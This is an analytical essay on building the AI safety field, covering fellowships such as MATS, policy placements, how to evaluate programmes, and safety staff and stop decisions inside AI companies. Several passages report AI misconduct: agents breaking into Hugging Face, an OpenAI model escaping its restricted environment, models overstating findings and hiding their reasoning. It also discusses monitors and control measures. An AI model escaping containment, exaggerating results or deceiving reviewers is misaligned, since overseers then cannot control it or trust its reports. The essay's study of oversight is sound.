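Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. It began in the 1960s, and half a century later companies had preserved only about 250 people. Its early advocates sought publicity before they had done much research and were dismissive of cryobiologists, who study how cold affects living tissue and could have helped them most. According to a history by a cryonics supporter, cryobiologists called the advocates frauds, changed the rules of professional societies to keep them out and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels.

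In the 1980s Eric Drexler proposed tiny machines that would build objects atom by atom. His popular writing attracted a great deal of attention but irritated many chemists, and the American government's nanotechnology programme later largely left out him and his ideas.

Muehlhauser is very unsure how much these quarrels mattered, since both fields may have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. But courtesy has almost no downside for a new field, and AI safety has good reason to stay on friendly terms with machine learning because it recruits many of its researchers there.

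### Luck and timing

Outside events decided much of the result even where people planned carefully. Economists and writers who wanted freer markets held a founding meeting of 26 people in 1938, then spent decades training academics and starting institutes. Their chance came in the 1970s, when growth stalled while prices kept rising and governments lost faith in the dominant theory. They also had rich supporters, because their policies suited large companies. A field that asks companies to accept stricter rules can't count on the same support.

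American environmentalists relied less on large donors, but public opinion moved sharply in their favour. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of people who picked pollution as a problem that needed more government attention rose from 17 to 53 per cent. One of the movement's strongest legal tools was a senator's 1969 bill that required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. The main environmental groups had played almost no part in the bill, and only later noticed that it allowed them to sue.

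Geriatric medicine grew more deliberately. From the early 1980s to 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation made 560 grants, worth $451 million, mostly to train doctors, nurses and social workers to care for old people. It also helped get geriatrics questions into licensing examinations, which gave medical schools a reason to teach the subject. Even allowing for inflation, this cost several times as much as early bioethics, so the cost of building a field is hard to predict from earlier cases.

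Both deliberate funding and outside events have helped the field of AI safety grow. The foundation Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it paid for training when very few other donors took the risks seriously, and that it made a first grant of $250,000 to the programme that became MATS. More recently, the news has drawn some people to the field. SPAR, a remote research programme, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos, which runs SPAR, says many applicants mentioned recent events, such as the incident in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It adds that many of the extra applications were weak.

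### Inside a research fellowship

Many newcomers to AI safety research now enter through a fellowship, a few months of paid work under an experienced researcher. MATS has published the most detail about how it chooses people. For its summer 2026 fellowship, it asked applicants to describe their background and motivation, used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short, and then used language models to score the rest. On the largest track, experimental research, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent.

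The highest scorers could then apply to individual mentors, as could some lower scorers whom MATS advanced for other reasons. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines these exceptions. Mentors tested or interviewed applicants and ranked the ones they wanted. The table, from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, shows how many people were left at each stage.

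| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's advisers choose the mentors, and the mentors choose the fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". It means the staff don't have to judge every branch of research, but it may favour applicants who think like the field's current leaders.

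MATS has had more offers of mentoring than it could use, even though employers complain of too few supervisors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 people offered to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take only 80 fellows. Guiding a fellow for a few months is a smaller commitment than managing an employee, and MATS may not have thought all 87 were good enough.

The summer 2026 fellowship ran for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Fellows received a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing. In the autumn programme each fellow also has a research manager, and MATS says more than 80 per cent of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months. Training therefore takes most fellows about a year.

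Applications only partly predict how well fellows will do. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the marks their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in marks in three successive rounds. Scores on a coding test predicted fairly well who would get in but had almost no correlation with mentors' marks, and the analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

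That conclusion goes a little too far. Applicants who did badly on the test rarely became fellows, so nobody knows how mentors would have rated most of them. The same problem applies to the officer candidates Admiral Rickover rejected. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues likewise found that nothing they measured in applications to American programmes for physician-scientists predicted students' later performance or careers, but a study of admitted students can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

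Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, yet many admit fewer people than they have room for. The rates are low partly because people apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of ten fellowships would have about a 26 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

Applications also take a lot of time. If each of MATS's 2,203 applicants spent five hours applying, the total was about six years of full-time work. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* argues that applying can still be worthwhile for people with free time or poorly paid alternatives. By the same reasoning, long applications put off busy, well-paid professionals, whom the field needs most.

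Research fellowships will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Programmes for other roles, such as journalism or running organisations, will train only about 300, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. IAPS, a think tank, drew thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but found only a few qualified applicants for a job helping to run the fellowship. Some programmes have begun to adjust, including MATS, which added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

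### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded start-ups in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found a similar share working in the field. Clay calls the figure preliminary. It covers only alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which Clay estimates is a third to a half of them, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. More than 10 per cent of the alumni had gone on to another fellowship.

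Such figures can be far off when many people don't respond. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed alumni of the programme's first four rounds and received answers from 72 of them, or 46 per cent. Of those who answered, 78 per cent were doing alignment work. The share among all alumni could therefore be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were.

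Some placements don't make AI safer. MATS lists three alumni who said they were working on AI capabilities, including two who helped train new models at Anthropic. That is a small number, but some people think AI safety work has done more harm than good by speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this view but holds that harmful results of field-building are much rarer than good ones.

Estimates of the field's size also depend on which jobs are counted. According to 80,000 Hours, the training organisation BlueDot has reached over 7,000 people with its courses, and almost 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. Stephen McAleese put the whole field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Either most of the field has taken a BlueDot course, or the BlueDot figure includes many jobs that McAleese left out.

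*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 survey by Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, a funder. The team asked a few hundred people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four strongest influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded (80,000 Hours gives the figure as over 60 per cent). University groups came first, with 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent. Only 2 per cent named MATS, which was still small then.

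The survey is good evidence that such programmes reached many of the people now in the field. It is weaker evidence of how many would have stayed out without them, and it did not include people who lost interest after a bad experience. Several programmes can also count the same person as a success. Bergal describes a student, Adam, who joined a reading group at Harvard, met a researcher at one of its retreats, went through MATS and then got a job at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If the reading group, the retreat and MATS each count Adam, adding their totals together counts him three times.

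### Scientists in legislatures and agencies

Policy fellowships place people with technical training in government offices, usually for a year or two. In 1973 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and other scientific societies sent seven scientists and engineers to work in Congress. The programme has since had roughly 4,000 fellows, many of them in executive agencies. Scientific societies pay for most of the fellows in Congress, and the agencies pay for their own.

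TechCongress, which started in 2015, has placed more than a hundred technology specialists with members and committees of Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service began in 2022 and focuses on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts 15 to 20 fellowships within the AI safety community that prepare people for policy work, and guesses that they produce a few hundred graduates a year. Some of these fellowships teach policy research, so this figure overlaps with the one for research fellowships.

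A member of the House of Representatives may employ no more than 18 permanent staff, who have to cover everything from farming to defence. A fellow brings expertise to the office at little or no cost and learns by taking part how Congress works, which is hard to teach in a classroom. Some fellows stay, such as Chris Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher who came to Senator Ron Wyden's office through TechCongress and remained as an adviser.

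AAAS has said that 40 to 50 per cent of its fellows continue in policy work and that 20 to 25 per cent return to the sector they came from. Those who return can still be useful to policymakers, since a professor who knows how Congress works can advise it later. AAAS's evaluations have relied mainly on reports from fellows and their host offices, and the offices have little reason to criticise staff they get for free. These reports also can't show whether an office would have hired its own expert if it hadn't been given a fellow.

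The main criticism is that donors gain influence over legislation. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying through Horizon for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows drew attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that the licensing rules some fellows favoured could protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Horizon replied that it does not promote particular policies and that host offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies had helped pay for AI fellows AAAS placed in the Senate. AAAS said the companies had no say over who was chosen or where they worked.

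These replies answer the charge that donors give fellows orders, but donors can have influence without giving orders. If a donor pays for experts on catastrophic risk and nobody pays for experts on discrimination, offices will hear more about catastrophes. Refusing outside fellows might leave offices more dependent on lobbyists, whose employers usually have a more direct interest in the result. Congress could largely avoid the problem by paying for its own fellows or hiring more experts as permanent staff.

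### A test at the admission line

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If 80 of 100 alumni work in AI safety and 70 would have done so anyway, the programme added 10 people. If only 20 would have done so anyway, it added 60. The placement rate is 80 per cent in both cases. This rate also rises when a programme gets better at picking people who would have succeeded anyway, even if it teaches them nothing.

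Evaluators of the forecasting tournament assigned volunteers to training at random, so they could separate the effect of training from talent. AI safety programmes have no such evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examined 17 of them, on which donors had spent at least $70 million in total. None had published a comparison group of any kind, or even a follow-up of the people it rejected. Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving after what it called a "shallow retrospective", which identified about 80 people who had gone on to full-time AI safety jobs. Kairos believes it was responsible for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had not been through any other programme.

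Economists studying universities compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, because rejected applicants as a group were weaker on average. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) did this for all 35 public universities in Texas, using cut-offs in admission test scores. Applicants just above the cut-off were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree than those just below, and they eventually earned 8 per cent more.

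MATS could run a similar test with records it already has, using the cutoff between the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. For each mentor, an evaluator would compare the last people to receive an offer with the first people on that mentor's waiting list. The two groups should be much alike, since applications predict performance so poorly. The score needed to reach the mentors would be the wrong cutoff, because people who only just passed it almost never got a place.

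The evaluator should publish in advance which jobs will count as AI safety. Someone who doesn't know which applicants were admitted should then look up every applicant's job two years after the decision, including applicants who don't answer surveys. The time between decision and check has to be the same for everyone. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 26 of 42 fellows from one round had published research after about two years, but only 12 of 87 from a later round had after about six months.

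The following results are invented.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 60 |
| Took part, then or in a later round | 52 | 8 |
| Work in AI safety after two years | 42 (70%) | 33 (55%) |

An offer of a place raised the share of people working in AI safety by 15 percentage points. But some people declined their offers and others got in later, so the offer changed whether someone took part for only 44 people in 60, or 73 per cent. Dividing 15 by 0.73 gives an effect of about 20 points for those who took part because of the offer. That would be a good result for a short programme, though far less than one would expect from the 70 per cent placement rate.

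But sixty people in each group would be too few, because the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 17 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 240 in each group, the margin would fall to about 9 points. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so it could collect that many in a year and a half at most, or sooner by pooling its records with other programmes. If MATS still has the mentors' lists from earlier rounds, it could use those to get an answer without the two-year wait.

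Rokkanen (2015) explains in *Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* that a comparison of this kind measures the effect only on people near the admission cutoff, unless one makes stronger assumptions. Organisers object that a few outstanding fellows do most of the good, and those fellows are far above it. The effect on them could be smaller, if they would have found jobs anyway, or larger, if a good mentor helps them more. A lottery among all the strong applicants would settle this, but mentors are volunteers who want to choose whom they work with. Programmes also hope to get people into the field sooner, so evaluators should record whether and when each person started work.

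The test could also overstate what the field gains. If a fellow gets a job that would otherwise have gone to someone on the waiting list, the fellow counts as a success and the other person as a failure, although the field has the same number of workers. In a large French experiment, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that help with job-hunting benefited young graduates partly at the expense of others looking for work.

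This could easily happen in AI safety, where beginners compete for few posts. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills add to what the field can do. A stronger résumé saves employers time in finding suitable people, but otherwise it may only move its owner ahead of someone equally good. An evaluator could learn which effect matters more by asking each employer of MATS alumni whether it would otherwise have hired someone just as able or left the post empty.

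## Safety staff inside AI companies, and how much of their work AI can do

Many people who want to make AI safer work for the companies that build it. In March 2026 Parmy Olson counted 373 full-time safety staff at four of these companies. They would make up between an eighth and a quarter of the AI safety field at its likely size in late 2026, but only about 3 per cent of the four companies' employees. In autumn 2026 some safety staff argued in public about whether people who fear AI should work at these companies at all.

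### Three departures

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a post on X that soon had more than 115 million views. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, rather than on a safety team. He thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure it was under, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate Anthropic's importance.

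Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about ten days earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton (2026) argued in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do them too much harm. He thought luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

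David Robinson led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left the company around the start of October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant. He thought OpenAI's practice of finding problems by releasing products and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and he expected the failures to grow as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

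Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). American nuclear regulators let an inspector stay at one plant for up to seven years. A company where so few people have been through several launches will struggle to learn from earlier ones, however able its recruits are.

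Resignations are poor evidence of what most employees think, because people who are content with their employer's safety work seldom publish essays about it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees at both companies no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. These unnamed sources are a small part of a workforce of thousands.

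Statements from senior people who stayed are harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising advanced models, added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Those who stay and those who leave largely agree about the danger, but disagree about where someone who recognises it can do the most good.

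### Leaving or staying

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, made the best-known case for leaving in his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts do not slow the race enough and sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warned of motivated reasoning, saying that for years he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that others would solve them, because he wanted to continue work he loved.

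He admitted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also had an interest in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that it lacked time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, so he had jobs to offer.

Whether leaving helps depends on who fills the post. If Anthropic replaces a safety researcher with somebody 90 per cent as good, it loses a tenth of one person's work, while an outside evaluator that hires the researcher gains an experienced member of staff. But if a company can replace a pretraining researcher just as easily, their departure hardly slows the race. So when people are easy to replace, most of the benefit of their leaving comes from what they do next. On this view, Benton's move is clearly useful, while Coxon, who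 left the industry altogether, contributed mainly by drawing attention to the danger.

If the most worried safety staff leave, a company's safety decisions also pass to people who worry less, even if the replacements are just as competent. This matters most in jobs where one person can veto a project.

The best published case for staying at an AI company is *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 essay by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a developer in a rush that takes little interest in the risk of losing control of its AI. Perhaps ten of its employees take the risk seriously. They can't make the company stop or accept burdensome precautions, but they can install less demanding ones, such as monitoring what the AI does, and gather evidence that might persuade others. Shlegeris thought outside researchers could help by developing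 measures that such a small group could put in place.

This argument doesn't depend on the company being responsible, so examples of irresponsibility don't refute it. It does depend on precautions that take little money or effort reducing the risk noticeably, and on the ten not making a reckless company look safe enough to escape regulation. Bengio's objection about making models easier to ship applies directly to the ten. A monitor that catches half of an AI system's escape attempts is useful if the company would have run the system anyway, but harmful if the company runs it only because it has the monitor.

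The debate that Mills describes has given safety staff another reason to stay at AI companies. Some employees want the companies to reserve their most capable models for internal use. Outside testers, including those in government, would then have fewer chances to examine the models, since many tests take place shortly before a release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". If the companies keep these models internal, their own staff may be the only people who know what the models can do.

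Insiders cannot always share what they know. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, although nobody has reported a link with Robinson's resignation. Employees can still act together without revealing secrets. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon urging researchers to consider whether to "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning.

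More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already done something similar in July, when they signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. Politicians would find it hard to dismiss such people as ignorant of the technology. But their appeal to the government suggests that even very senior employees doubted their companies could slow down alone.

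Neither side has measured how much anyone achieved by staying or leaving. Taken together, their arguments favour leaving if an employee speeds up AI development, or is a safety researcher whom an outside body needs more than the company does. They favour staying if the employee has access or authority that nobody outside the company could replace.

### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI has published the most about this, partly because it has had to stop its own work. In August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also kept its largest planned run on hold. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filters around its restricted training environment and reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI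 pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed and that the company halted training of its most capable models.

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for deciding whether a training run may start or continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power also use them. The team in charge of a run writes one covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it confines the model and how it watches for trouble. Somebody outside the team then writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the case, and the team must answer it. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, a journalist for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the case finally goes to the head of research or a research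 vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

Lilienthal's board had no check like a dissent report in 1946, when nobody was well placed to challenge Oppenheimer's mistake about reactor fuel. The vetoes also offer protection, but how much depends on whether the three reviewers judge separately. Suppose each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run. If their errors are independent, all three approve it in 0.8 per cent of cases. If they rely on the same flawed evidence and reach a shared judgement in half of all cases, the figure rises to about 10 per cent.

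OpenAI's reviewers are unlikely to be fully independent, since two of the three lead research. The company has also put its safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, so the head of safety may report to someone whose job includes finishing models. Such a merger does let one manager order researchers to fix a fault without negotiating between departments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for each kind of risk all reported to the head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

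Releases have followed a different rule, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company began rewriting in August 2026. Under the framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot veto a release itself. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

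A company's computers can now stop a run quickly, but deciding to stop it can take much longer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision, and also halts it if the system itself breaks down. Under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The teams must then pause the run unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Fortune, 2026). Up to an hour could therefore pass between the detection and the decision to stop the run.

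This arrangement gives a rare basis for estimating how many people one safety task needs. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee covers about 35 of them after holidays and training. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes about five people, and staffing one in each of the three teams takes about 15. Fewer would be needed if they could be on call at home. If the monitors raised 100 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, the checking alone would occupy ten people, rising to a hundred people at 1,000 alerts a day. Under the September guidelines, monitors should catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, which usually means accepting more false alarms.

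Vetoing a run takes only one person, but that person must be willing to do it. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and cited a recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security. OpenAI's two pauses also show that companies will sometimes stop, but both followed serious incidents. OpenAI's guidelines are too new to show whether a reviewer would veto an important run based on an argument alone.

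No one outside the companies holds any of these vetoes. When OpenAI decided in September to scrap a model called Astra 6.1, Jasper Jackson wrote in Transformer that this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI should not be the one to make it. A company that gives its safety staff real authority can take that authority away, and its rivals remain free to continue.

### How much research AI can lead

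A small safety staff might manage all this if AI did much of the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Model raters can assess far more work than people have time to read, but they may share the blind spots of the model they are rating. Using several raters may not help much, since Kohli found that nine AI judges were only about as informative as two independent ones. If the ratings were equally generous in both months, the rise is more reliable than the level. Who "led" a piece of work is also partly a matter of judgement when a person chose the question and Claude chose the steps.

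Researchers may be doing as much as before even if Claude leads 26 per cent of experiments. If researchers lead 100 experiments a month and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for, Claude's share is 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent. The extra experiments may also be less valuable than those that people had already thought worth their time.

In October the research group Epoch AI tested a harder ability in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the human method had raised a score from 40 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 43 and 40.4. Both models overstated their findings in their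 write-ups.

Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence that they could have invented it. The test also set a high standard because it compared the models with an idea that had worked. Most human researchers given the same problem and budget would probably have failed to match it too. One task can't establish how good AI is at research in general, and the companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

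In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two questions from unpublished human research, so the agents could not find the answers online. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Those researchers knew the questions better than anyone, so they were well qualified to judge, but they may have favoured their own approach. Two questions are also a very small sample.

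These findings are compatible with Anthropic's estimate, because much of a company's research consists of tasks that are easier than inventing a new method. They are also compatible with AI's achievements in mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased version of Claude had helped produce the proof. A computer can often check whether a mathematical proof is valid, but nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI safety experiment asked the right question or whether its result will hold for a more capable model.

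### Fewer people, or more people who can judge

AI could let a small safety staff do far more, or it could leave them with more results than they can evaluate. The outcome depends on how much of the work is judgment. In a hypothetical safety project, people spend 80 hours running experiments and 20 hours choosing them and judging the results. If AI cuts the 80 hours to 8, the project still takes 28 hours of people's time, 20 of them spent on choosing and judging.

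| | Running experiments | Choosing and judging | Total hours | Projects per person, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| With AI, judging takes as long as before | 8 | 20 | 28 | 3.6 |
| With AI, judging takes twice as long | 8 | 40 | 48 | 2.1 |
| With AI, judging takes five times as long | 8 | 100 | 108 | 0.9 |

In the second row, even if AI ran the experiments without taking any human time, output would rise only fivefold, because the 20 hours of judging would remain. The third row may be more realistic. A reviewer who knows that a model's write-ups exaggerate has to check the data behind them, and some of Mills's sources described advanced models that hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it. In the last row, AI makes the team slightly slower.

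The mix of staff also changes. If senior people do all the choosing and judging, a team of 100 originally needed 20 of them, but it needs 71 in the second row and 83 in the third. This agrees with employers' expectation that automation will make junior technical staff less useful and people with research judgement more useful. An organisation that only wanted to keep doing the same number of projects would need just 28 people in the second row, but 20 of them would still have to be senior.

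If AI systems produce many proposals and few are sound, even an accurate reviewer could also approve mostly unsound ones. Suppose the systems produce 1,000 ideas for aligning a model and ten are sound. A reviewer who recognises 90 per cent of the sound ideas and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the rest would approve about 58, only nine of them sound. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and with independent errors, checked the approved ideas, about 11 would remain, eight of them sound. But the second check would probably achieve less than this, because two experts may well be misled by the same argument, especially if a model has learned to write what reviewers like.

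AI can most safely extend the work of a small staff where its errors are easy to detect. A tester can confirm a reported security hole by trying to exploit it, so one person can direct many AI systems that look for holes. But the tester can't conclude that a system is secure just because the AI found nothing. AI is also suited to writing software that runs known tests and to sorting routine alerts, provided that people regularly check a random sample of what it didn't flag.

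AI is much less suited to deciding which dangers to test for, judging a safety case or approving a release. It can help by drafting a dissent report or finding missing evidence, but a person still has to decide which objections matter. The number of people with a veto need not grow with the amount of research, though each will have more to read and may come to depend on AI summaries. Using AI to check AI reduces the reading only if people have another way to learn how often the checker is wrong.

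Heavy use of AI could also leave fewer people able to judge safety work in the future. Beginners learn judgement partly by running experiments and finding out why they failed, and AI takes over that work first. A company racing its competitors has little reason to pay someone for years to learn by doing what a model does more cheaply, especially if that person may then leave for a rival. Funders who want experienced reviewers in five years may have to pay for that training themselves.
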